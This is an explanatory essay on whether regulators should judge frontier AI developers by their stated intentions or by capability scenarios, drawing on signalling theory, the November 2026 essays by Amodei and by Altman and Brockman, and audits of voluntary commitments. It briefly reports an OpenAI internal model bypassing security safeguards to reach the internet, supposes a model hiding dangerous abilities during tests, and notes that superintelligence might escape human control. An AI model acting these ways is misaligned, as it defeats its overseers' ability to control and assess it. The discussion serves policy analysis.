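# Stated Intentions and Capability Scenarios in the Regulation of AI Developers

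## What does it mean to judge a developer by its intentions or by its models' capabilities?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little help. Governments that worry about these models can judge a developer by its stated intentions, meaning anything it says about what it plans, promises or would do, whether in a policy, a pledge, an interview or a hearing. Or they can judge it by what its models could do in a worked-out scenario, whatever the developer intends. Military planners have argued for decades over the same choice between preparing for what a rival wants and preparing for what it could do.

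On the morning of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he asked for legislation that would slow his own company along with its rivals. Hours later, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may outpace people. Amodei wanted the limits in law, while Altman and Brockman wanted shared standards and, as InfoCom's Greek-language article *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) noted, left open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments would play. Democrats were due to take over both houses of Congress in January, as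 Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, so a law had become more likely than it was in the summer.

Observers drew incompatible conclusions. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) took the essays as an admission that the companies trust neither themselves nor each other, and suggested believing it. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs large companies can absorb but start-ups cannot. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams, thought the essay very good but did not expect Anthropic to act on it, because the only federal bill the company had supported did none of the things the essay recommends. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public for the first time two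 weeks earlier, so Amodei was now writing for investors too.

These are all opinions about what the companies want. Even if a regulator knew for certain that all three executives meant what they said, it would not know whether the next model can help someone break into a power station, or whether the safeguards against that would work.

### Forecasts, policies, promises and reports of fact

The November essays and the announcements around them contain both requests for laws, which are neither true nor false, and statements that can turn out to be either. It helps to sort the statements by what would make them true.

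A forecast is a claim about what will happen, and someone whose forecast fails may still have been honest. In the September essay that preceded this one, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Whether he is right depends on what happens, not on Anthropic's sincerity. The word "could" also makes the claim hard to refute, since it would be compatible with ten years without the cures. Bullock, a critic, predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong federal and state safety laws. He proposed testing this by drafting the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it. His forecast is easier to check than Amodei's.

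A policy is a rule that a developer applies now and may change. Anthropic announced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During those days, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, the company will not use the model for research on making later models more capable. Using it for that research on day five would make Anthropic's description of its policy false, but openly scrapping the waiting period next spring would not, because Amodei presented the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports. The most important policies of this sort are safety frameworks, the published documents in which developers tie capability thresholds to the protections a model must have once it crosses them.

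Amodei writes in his essay that he believes people can build AI safely, and promises in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic's leaders would break this promise only if they lost that belief and carried on. Nobody outside the company can see what they believe, and Amodei gives no measurement that would trigger a stop. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, complained that he could find no explanation of why Amodei expects to notice if safe development became impossible, and then to stop.

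A commitment is a stated intention specific enough that an outsider could tell whether the developer kept it. The promise to stop is not that specific. Anthropic's offer to host embedded evaluators comes closer. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer for a period, with access to its internal systems and staff. Anthropic promised them access like an employee's, and they can say whether they got it. Amodei reports that the work has begun, while Mowshowitz says the access has fallen short of the promise. A third party could check who is right.

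A report of fact concerns the past or the present, so the developer's later actions cannot make it true. For example, Anthropic said that no security incident had prompted its decision to delay its next model, and that it had found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. OpenAI said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and that the pause had set it back against competitors. Such an account is testimony when outsiders cannot readily check it, whether the developer gives it to a legislature, a regulator or the public. An attestation is a developer's formal statement of fact to an assessor who has no means of checking it.

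A sentence can be both a promise and a report. Anthropic said that it was delaying pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. That is partly a promise about when training will start. It is also a report that the company had planned to start in November, and the report would be false if the company had no such plan, even if training starts on the day Anthropic named. A regulator who treats the whole sentence as a promise will check that training starts in January but never ask about the November plan, even though the company's sacrifice depends on it.

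### One model, one water utility

An example with invented figures helps explain the terms used in the other way of judging. It involves a model that is good at finding flaws in software and a water utility that runs its pumps from a computer network.

A model's capability is what someone can get it to do with a competent effort. To measure it here, testers would build a copy of the utility's network, remove the model's tendency to refuse, give it proper tools and plenty of time, and count how often it reaches the pump controls. Suppose it succeeds in 12 of 20 attempts. A lazy tester with poor tools might have recorded no successes with the same model, which is why the definition requires competence. A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because 12 successes prove that the model can do it, while 20 failures may only mean that nobody has yet found the right way to ask.

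Propensity is what the model tends to do unasked. To measure it, the testers give the same model an ordinary job on the same copied network, such as installing updates on the office computers, and count how often it enters the pump controls anyway. Suppose it does so once in 500 runs. A very low propensity is reassuring to the utility that uses the model, but it is irrelevant to an attacker, who would tell the model to enter the controls. So a developer who points to a model's good conduct in everyday use has said very little about its capability.

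A safeguard is a measure meant to block a step on the way to harm. The developer might train the model to refuse requests to attack infrastructure, or restrict its more advanced security functions to vetted customers. It might also guard the model's weights, the files of numbers that make up the trained system, so that a thief cannot run a private copy and strip out the refusals. None of these measures lowers the 12 out of 20, because they make the ability harder to reach without removing it.

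A capability scenario combines these pieces into a step-by-step path from what the model can do to a specified harm, with the evidence and uncertainty at each step. In the example, a man with a grudge and modest skills opens an account and gets past the model's refusals. The model finds a weakness in the utility's remote-access software, moves from the office computers to the pumps, and changes the chemical dosing before the night shift notices. The laboratory test provides evidence about the middle of this path. Hired testers can provide evidence about the earlier step by trying to talk the model out of its refusals, and for the last step a regulator would do better to ask the utility's engineers. Every step involves uncertainty. For example, the copied network had no defenders watching it, and the real one might.

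Some critics doubt that anyone can test models well enough to base regulation on the results. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued on the day the November essays appeared that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine a model's potential future dangers. They feared that approving models one by one would give companies official approval to carry on dangerously, as Common Dreams reported. Their objection applies most strongly to tests that find no danger, for the reason already given. It applies less to the 12 successes, which remain valid whatever else the testers missed.

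### Where the argument for capability comes from

J. David Singer, an American political scientist, gave the military version of the debate its best-known formula in 1958, in an article called *Threat-Perception and the Armament-Tension Dilemma*:

perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Both factors are one side's estimates of the other, and neither has units. Because they are multiplied, a neighbour who hates you but has no army is no threat, and neither is one with a vast army but no conceivable wish to use it. Between these extremes, the more hostile he seems, the more each extra division adds to the threat. In *Deterrence and Perception* (1982), Robert Jervis drew a related distinction between the harm an actor can inflict and the perceived probability that he will inflict it, which turns the product into something like an expected loss. He added that deterrence can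 go wrong when the two sides hold different beliefs about the harm or its probability.

Even if capability and intent count equally, a planner has reasons to put capability first. Capability is easier to observe, since photographs can show missile silos but not plans. Intentions are also said to change faster than capabilities. A government can fall overnight, while a navy takes a decade to build. This matters because the planner needs to know the rival's intent when his own preparations are ready. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that the rival's aims change, and a new defence takes five years to build. The chance that today's aims last that long is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about one in three. Even perfect knowledge of the rival's current aims would be a poor guide to its aims in five years, while a current count of its ships would still be roughly right. So the planner assumes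 some cautious value for intent and bases the decision on the capability estimate.

That caution has harmful effects, and Singer's article was largely about them. When each side treats the other's weapons as evidence of hostile plans, each arms in response and then looks more hostile to the other. Under the formula, this reasoning counts the same evidence twice. If a rival doubles its arsenal, estimated capability doubles. If the observer also takes the new weapons as a sign of doubled hostility, perceived threat quadruples.

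The usual cautionary tale is the Team B exercise of 1976. George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts review the same secret material as the agency's analysts and write a rival estimate of Soviet strategic forces. The best-remembered panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, accused the agency of counting hardware and neglecting Soviet aims, which the panel believed included the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Team B therefore did not simply put capability first. It went wrong in how it filled gaps in the evidence about both intentions and capabilities. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet navy had a working system for detecting submarines without sound, but reasoned that one might be in service anyway. It expected perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984; Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise, put the real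 number at 235.

The panel had some excuse, since American estimates of Soviet missiles in the 1960s had been too low. But once an analyst treats missing evidence as a sign of concealment, no observation can lower the estimate. An AI regulator would reason the same way if it watched a model fail a test for dangerous abilities and concluded that the model was hiding them. A model might do that, and it would be worth checking, but the regulator should be able to name a result that would end the suspicion. Pipes's panel could not have named one for the submarine detector it suspected.

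### What observers of intent look at

In practice, everyone considers intent when making an assessment, and the evidence suggests that people estimate it poorly. In *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), Keren Yarhi-Milo, then a political scientist at Princeton, examined which indicators leaders and intelligence services use to judge an adversary's long-term aims. Her three cases were American views of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency, American views of it during Ronald Reagan's second term, and British views of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She drew on more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, as well as interviews.

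She compared three explanations. On the behaviour thesis, observers ignore cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker can make without loss whether or not they are true, and watch for costly signals, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, which would be damaging for a state that did not mean it. On the capabilities thesis, they infer intent from weapons, giving particular weight to large changes like a unilateral cut. On her own selective attention thesis, political leaders rely on their prior expectations, their private theories of how such adversaries behave, and the most vivid evidence, above all their impressions from meeting the other side in person. Intelligence services rely on military inventories, because they have spent years learning to count them. The records fitted her thesis better than the other two.

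Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the observers were right, which would have required establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed about their own aims at the time. Her study is therefore good evidence of observers' habits, but it doesn't show which indicator works best. It also covers only three cases, all involving rival states.

Still, the same habits seem likely to appear in AI regulation. A legislator who has questioned a chief executive in person has vivid evidence, while an agency that tests models has scores. They may come to different views of the same company for reasons that have little to do with the company. Yarhi-Milo also expected people who start out distrustful to discount even costly reassurance, either as deception or as a by-product of the other side's own interests. Sacks and Bullock both fit this pattern: Sacks read the request for regulation as a commercial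 manoeuvre, and Bullock read it as talk that hides a race. Either man may still be right, but a regulator persuaded by one of them might ask what evidence would have changed his mind, which Bullock, at least, has stated.

### A developer is not an adversary

In Singer's formula, intent means the wish to do harm. Nobody in the dispute over the November essays suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI wants water supplies poisoned. If their intent is zero, the perceived threat is also zero, however capable their models become. That result is clearly wrong, because the formula suits a general who owns a missile and also decides whether to fire it. Other people can use a developer's model to do harm, and the model can also do harm without any human deciding that it should.

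The man with the grudge in the water example is a misuser: he wants the harm, and the developer merely supplied the means. A thief who copied the model's weights would be another. An accident can happen without ill will from anyone, as when a contractor asks the model to attack the copied network as a safety exercise but types the address of the real one by mistake, and the model does what he asked. Harm can also come from the model's own behaviour. Business Standard reports that an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and gained access to the internet without authorisation, and that OpenAI's pause in September followed. Altman and Brockman argue in their essay that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues what its makers intend, might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

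A developer with excellent intentions still faces all of these risks, but a regulator should consider its intentions as well as its models. Amodei makes a good case for this that does not depend on trusting him. Whether someone can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of the model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, and on whether the developer is willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that good choices can make the risks very small. He grants, however, that for today's systems safeguards do in practice solve most of the problems other than the economic and social ones. That agreement is enough here, because if the developer's choices change the size of the risk, a regulator has to care what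 the developer will choose.

So intent belongs in the calculation, in a different place from where Singer had it. The useful question about a developer is whether it will build the safeguard, pay for it, and leave it switched on in the week when a competitor releases something better. Amodei himself wrote in September that a commercial race to the bottom can make the dangers more acute. The keep probability is the chance that a promised safeguard will be in place in the situation where it is needed. With it, the formula for one path to harm becomes:

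chance of harm = A × C × (1 − K × B)

A is the chance that someone or something starts down the path in a given year, C the chance that the model can complete it, K the keep probability, and B the chance that the safeguard, if present, blocks the attempt. In the water utility example, again with invented numbers, A is 10%, C is 50% and B is 90%. The yearly chance of harm is 0.5% if the developer is certain to keep its promise (K = 100%), 2.75% if it is as likely as not to keep it (K = 50%), and 5% with no safeguard at all. If C is zero, K makes no difference. A regulator therefore has strong reason to study a company's character once its models can do something terrible, but little reason before then.

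This is a simplification. Limits on who may use a model both lower A and block attempts, and a company under financial pressure may drop several safeguards at once, so multiplying their separate chances of failure would understate the risk. The simplification still shows that Amodei's and Altman's words in the November essays are at most evidence about K, and not about C.

The military argument about speed applies only in part. A trained model's abilities stay roughly the same until someone trains it further or gives it better tools, while its developer can rewrite a policy in an afternoon. The argument therefore holds for a decision about one existing model, but it fails for a decision about an industry over several years, because capability is also changing quickly. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and VandeHei and Allen counted eleven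 weeks from his September essay without a new law. A rule that names today's models and scores would be out of date before it took effect.

Of the arguments for judging by capability, the one from visibility carries over least well from weapons to AI. Satellites can photograph a missile silo without its owner's consent, but the best evidence of a model's capability is usually on the developer's own computers. OpenAI proposed to base its limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and published figures showing how its own models had improved on it. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values, and that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The figures also come from OpenAI's internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.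 A regulator who used this measure to judge OpenAI only by capability would still depend on what OpenAI reports.

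## When does a company's statement tell a regulator anything?

A statement is evidence of what a company intends only if a company without that intention would be less likely to make it. Every developer claims to take safety seriously, so the claim is barely evidence that any particular developer does. In late November, Dario Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). His critics make the same complaint about him. Economists and political scientists have worked out fairly exactly when such talk is informative.

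### Talk that costs nothing

Cheap talk can be informative. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who must act on it, where the action affects them both. In the model, a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's reports only a rough range in which the truth lies.

Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100, while the regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator wants restrictions that match the danger, and the developer wants them 10 points lighter. If the regulator believed the developer's exact figures, a developer whose model scored 60 would report 50. The regulator would learn to add 10 points, the developer would learn to subtract another 10, and the figures would soon mean nothing.

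The developer can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 70. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "below" and 85 for "above". A developer whose model scores exactly 70 wants restrictions of 60, which is 25 points from either, so it doesn't care which message it sends. It prefers to say "below" if its model is safer than that and "above" if it is more dangerous, so it does best by telling the truth. If the two sides disagree by 25 points or more, this arrangement also fails, and nothing the developer says is informative.

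A regulator can learn something from a developer's free statements if their aims are close, but it should expect the statements to be vague. It also has to know whether the developer wants heavier or lighter rules than the regulator does. A developer that wanted rules 10 points heavier would have its cut-off at 30 instead of 70, and its warnings would cover everything from mild to extreme danger.

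### Talk that costs something

In a 1973 article on job markets, the economist Michael Spence explained how a difficult or expensive act can be informative when words are not. Suppose a degree teaches nothing useful, but able people find it easier to earn than others do. Employers can then treat the degree as evidence of ability, because fewer of the less able will think it worth the effort. The overall difficulty of the degree matters less than the difference in difficulty between the two groups. A 300-page safety report is expensive, but a rich developer can afford one just as easily whether it plans to keep its safeguards or drop them, so the expense is not evidence of its plans.

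Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, divided costly signals between states into two types. A leader can tie his hands, for example by making a public threat that voters will punish him for abandoning, or he can sink costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either type. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilising troops costs money but also makes the leader more likely to win a war, and showed that bluffing becomes possible again when an act has both effects. Similarly, computer security at an AI company protects dangerous models from thieves and trade secrets from competitors, so a developer that cared only about the secrets would pay for much of it anyway.

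In October 2023 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI in the brief *Decoding Intentions*. The brief sorts costly signals into four mechanisms according to when the sender pays and whether they can get the money back.

The first way a company can make its statement informative is by tying its hands. A developer that publicly commits to testing every model before release faces a penalty, in embarrassment or lost customers, only if it breaks its word. The penalty depends on someone noticing the breach and caring about it, and it is small if the company may rewrite the policy at will.

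With sunk costs, the sender bears the cost from the start. CSET's examples include licensing and registration requirements and large investments in facilities for testing AI systems. A government can use licensing requirements to show other governments it is serious. They are less useful to a regulator studying a company, because a company that obeys a compulsory licence reveals little about what it would do without one.

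Instalment costs begin later and recur. A developer would bear them if it agreed to continuing checks on how it uses the chips in its data centres. According to the brief, Anthropic also bore instalment costs when it delayed the first Claude until another company had released something similar. The regulator can check repeatedly whether a company is still bearing such costs.

Reducible costs are those the sender pays up front but may recover over time. CSET's example is investment in more interpretable models, whose workings people can understand. Such models may also be easier to repair and sell. The more of the money a developer expects to recover, the weaker the signal, since a company with no interest in safety might make the same investment.

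CSET cautions that companies may assess costs differently from governments, and that not every signal is intentional. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests also considering how hard a signal would be to fake. Any company can adopt a list of ethical principles, but letting unfriendly experts search its systems and publish what they find is harder unless it expects them to find little.

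### How much should a regulator change its mind?

A regulator can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pledge should change its estimate of a developer. The figures here are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer will keep a promised safeguard, and the developer then signs a pledge. Suppose also that 90% of firms that will keep the safeguard sign such pledges, as do 75% of firms that won't. Out of 200 firms, half of each kind, 90 that will keep the safeguard and 75 that won't would sign. The chance that a signatory will keep it is therefore 90 out of 165, or about 55%.

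Now suppose the developer does something costly instead, which 60% of keepers do but only 10% of the others. If there are 100 firms in each group, 70 firms do it, and 60 of those, or about 86%, are keepers.

| What the regulator observes | Keepers who do it | Others who do it | Keep probability if the firm does it | Keep probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a pledge | 90% | 75% | 55% | 29% |
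| A costly act | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| The same act, once regulators reward it | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

The last column shows that signing the pledge gives a regulator almost no information, but refusing to sign is about as bad a sign as failing to take the more demanding act. So it can be worth asking companies for promises that are easy to make, mainly to find out which ones refuse.

In the last row, regulators have started to treat the costly act as proof of good character, for instance by scheduling fewer inspections for firms that perform it. More firms without good character then find the act worthwhile, so it loses most of its value as evidence. A degree in Spence's model would lose its value as evidence in the same way if employers paid graduates so much that everyone enrolled.

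In the water utility example, the yearly chance of harm was 2.75% at a keep probability of 50%. The pledge lowers it to about 2.5%, and the costly act lowers it to about 1.1%. Several costly acts would lower it further, but only if they are separate pieces of evidence. A company that publishes a safety report, funds a safety prize and sponsors a safety conference may be doing all three to impress the same investors. In that case, the regulator should treat the three acts as little more evidence than one.

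### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

A public argument in October 2026 gave regulators eighteen real examples on which to test this. Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft AI safety bill, which leaked and drew heavy criticism. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that the company's reply still avoided the main issue. Amodei answered him at length two days later, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported. Each man offered nine examples of Anthropic's conduct, and Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed both sets in thezvi.

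Calvin listed acts that he thought contradicted the company's stated aims. Four concern its growth: an in-house chip team, deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy use of that power to speed up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks. He also cited the company's safety policies, which no longer require it to stop on its own and set no binding limits on its internal use of models. The rest of his list was a letter to Congress that the company later walked back, the remark "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft bill itself.

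Amodei replied that the four growth items are ordinary business and older than his call to slow down. They are indeed weak evidence of motive. He believes that Anthropic can raise the industry's standards only from the frontier, and a sincere company with that belief would buy as many chips as an insincere one. But the purchases affect how easily Anthropic could later keep a promise to slow down. Nick Patience, a technology analyst, put its compute commitments at about $895 billion, of which $70 billion falls due over the next twelve months. By taking on those bills, Anthropic has tied its hands, in Fearon's sense, and committed itself to growing. Calvin's point about research spending also has some support. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reported that less than a third of the $8.9 billion the company spent on computing in the first half of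 the year went to serving customers. But research and development includes training ordinary products and studying safety, so the figure doesn't show how much went into automating AI research.

Amodei defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. A regulator could accept this and still consider the company less likely to keep its promises, because flexibility removes the penalty for breaking them, which is what made the earlier promises informative. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi described the new policy as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments.

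The draft bill is probably the most informative item on Calvin's list, since Anthropic wrote it for a few people who could act on it and did not expect the public to read it. In comments that appear in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI found it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from the summer. Anthropic's draft gave regulators almost no power to write new rules and less power to order an emergency shutdown, but it was stronger on outside auditors, whom companies would have to employ continuously. Bullock also offered an innocent explanation for the weak parts, saying those were the powers that a president who disliked a particular AI company could most easily abuse. Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, gave another explanation in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does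 Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He wrote that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to put into legal language.

Amodei's own list consists of acts that he says made AI safer and cost Anthropic money or influence. He conceded that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each, and in most cases it isn't difficult:

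- **Supporting SB 53**, California's AI safety law, was politically risky, Amodei says. It also let Anthropic help write the rules it would live under.
- **Strict biological filters** block so many harmless requests that biologists joke about them and competitors advertise their own laxer models. They also protect Anthropic from the scandal and lawsuits that a bioweapon would bring.
- **Holding back its Mythos models** from general release between February and June gave up part of its lead over rivals, by Amodei's account. It also made the models famous.
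- **Asking the government for power to block model releases** brought attacks from the industry. It would constrain competitors as well.
- **Its clash with the US military in February** could have done the company serious damage. According to Semafor, it also brought out admirers who chalked messages of encouragement outside the headquarters.
- **Backing export controls on chips to China** angers industry partners on whom Anthropic depends, but it also handicaps Chinese rivals.
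- **Refusing to sell to companies controlled from China** loses business, and may make it harder for them to copy Claude.
- **Publishing long reports on its models' risks** takes staff time. The reports also advertise how capable the models are.
- **Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund** is plainly expensive, but it is evidence of generosity more than of how the company will treat a safeguard.

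An act can still be evidence of a company's intentions when the company had another motive for it. How strong the evidence is depends on how often a company with only that other motive would have done the same thing. Fear of lawsuits explains why a developer would have biological filters, but it explains less well why the filters would be strict enough to drive away biologists, whose work Amodei says he particularly wants to support. The filters are therefore the best evidence on his list, and they are also the kind of safeguard whose keep probability the regulator wants to estimate. The Mythos delay comes close, although outsiders have only Amodei's word for what the company sacrificed. Mowshowitz accepts that the listed acts were costly but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to act, including some that the public couldn't see. Amodei's sister Daniela, the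 company's president, weakened the general case for treating safety work as a sacrifice when she told Stanford business students that "it's actually really good for business to be safe", as The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026) reported.

Both lists are also selective, and arguing over single items can't fix that. Each man chose his examples from the hundreds of decisions Anthropic made in a year. Amodei thinks his list far outweighs Calvin's, but with that many decisions to choose from, either man could find nine examples for his side whether the company sided with safety 10% of the time or 90%. A regulator would learn more from a complete set, such as every delay safety staff requested in the past year, with the length they asked for and the length they got.

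### Why would a company warn people about its own product?

Courts sometimes admit second-hand testimony if the original speaker said something against his own interest, on the theory that people rarely invent facts that hurt them. By the same reasoning, an AI executive's warning that his industry's products could kill people would deserve more belief than his reassurances, but only if the warning hurts him.

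Anthropic's warnings have hurt the company. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered it to cut off foreigners' access to two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it responded by disabling both for everyone. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, opposed the order, but told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Anthropic was partly to blame for it because the company had made Mythos sound far beyond every other model. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei's warnings for feeding public hostility to data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei defends AI warnings* (2026). Anthropic needs those data centres. Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, argued that developers have some incentive not to raise false alarms, and that they may be the best placed to recognise a near-disaster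 because they see how people use their models. The rules Anthropic asks for would also bind Anthropic. The company told Fortune (2025) that its proposed transparency standard covered itself as well as its competitors.

David Sacks, Amodei's most persistent opponent in government, has a different explanation. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring account of Sacks on a partisan site, traces his case to May 2025. That month he granted that loss of control and mass unemployment were legitimate worries, but said that Anthropic hyped them beyond the evidence and must have an agenda. By October he had identified that agenda as regulatory capture. In August 2026 he compared Amodei's proposed testing body to the DMV, the American vehicle licensing offices known for their queues. Sacks could add that capture has happened in other industries,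 and that sincere people can take part in it.

Some of the other suggested motives have nothing to do with rivals' costs. The Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (September 2026) reported several views on what the companies stood to gain. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, said that warnings made them look like safe investments before their stock market listings and made it harder for smaller firms to compete. Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms such as military use. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies were offering to choose their own evaluators rather than asking for more oversight by his old agency. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns, feared that the talk would use up the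 political will for real limits.

These critics can't all be right, since Sacks thinks that Anthropic wants heavy regulation and Kokotajlo thinks that the talk of regulation is a way to avoid it. The leaked bill fits Kokotajlo's fear better, because it was weakest on the powers a heavy-handed regulator would want most. SB 53 also fits Sacks's view poorly, because it applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as The Decoder reported. His charge is stronger where rivals give their models away. Anthropic has released no open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Masnick (2026) accused it in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. Amodei denies wanting a ban and has called less capable open-weight models "a public good", according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

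A company can also want regulation out of self-interest without wanting to hurt anyone. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two firms, one that builds a general-purpose AI system and one that adapts it for a particular use. In some cases, minimum safety standards leave both firms better off and make the product safer, because each can invest in safety knowing that the other must do so too. Rational firms would then ask for the standards. This fits Amodei's claim that he wants to slow down but can't do it alone. In other cases, however, a weak standard applied only to the second firm leads the first to cut safety spending, making the product less safe than it would be with no standard. So even a company that sincerely wants regulation may ask for the wrong rule, and the regulator still has to assess what the proposed rule would do.

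The most direct way to help separate these explanations would be to extend the test Bullock proposed and watch how Anthropic responds to a bill that is strict about dangerous models, exempts developers whose models test below a danger threshold, and lets the government pick the evaluators. A company worried about safety would lose little under such a bill. One that wanted protection from competitors would oppose the exemption, and one that wanted to look responsible without being constrained would oppose letting the government pick the evaluators. Anthropic's private lobbying would be better evidence than its public position, for the same reason that the leaked draft was better evidence than the essays.

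The timing of the warnings is a weaker test. If they were mainly for fundraising, they should have faded once the company had raised the money. Anthropic raised about $81 billion on the stock market in November, by Patience's figures, and Amodei published his call for legislation eleven days after the listing. This is only slight evidence against the fundraising explanation, because a company with $70 billion of bills due within a year still has to please investors.

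A regulator with access to internal documents could compare what staff tell each other about risks with what executives say in public. If the private estimates were much lower, that would prove Sacks's claim. The little evidence that has emerged suggests the opposite. An Axios report, carried by Ya Libnan, found widespread concern among employees at both Anthropic and OpenAI that new models may not be safe to release. But its sources were anonymous, and employees' fears don't establish what their chief executives believe.

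A warning is better evidence of a company's candor when it is harder to use as an advertisement. A company that announces its model is dangerously good at finding flaws in software is also telling security firms that the model is worth buying. An admission that the model ignored its instructions, or that testers got past its safeguards in an afternoon, is much harder to use that way. In either case, a regulator can ask for the model and check whether the claim is true without first settling the company's motives.

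## How often do companies keep their public commitments?

A regulator who knows nothing else about a developer can start from the base rate at which AI companies have kept their public promises. The water utility example used an invented 50% probability that a commitment would be kept. Several groups have tried to measure the actual rate, mostly by checking whether companies kept the promises they made to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Both sets of promises were voluntary and carried no penalty for breaking them.

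### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to look for flaws in their own models by attacking them, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report weaknesses, label AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

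Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the text. Two members of the team independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, so newspaper investigations did not count. The two scorers agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. The team attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

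OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the mean as 53% in the full text and 52% in the abstract of the published version. The 16 company scores they list average 52.5%.

The averages hide large differences between promises:

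| What the companies promised | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 100% |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
| Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share information with governments | 13% |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0% |

The paper gives two figures for model weights, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results section, but only 17% fits its other figures. Eleven companies scored zero on all three indicators and three companies met two, so the other two companies can have met only one each. That makes 8 points out of a possible 48, or about 17%.

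The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the same ranking, with labelling at the top and weight security at the bottom. The labelling score is inflated, however, because half of the companies make no models that produce sound or images, and all of these got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

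### What a zero means

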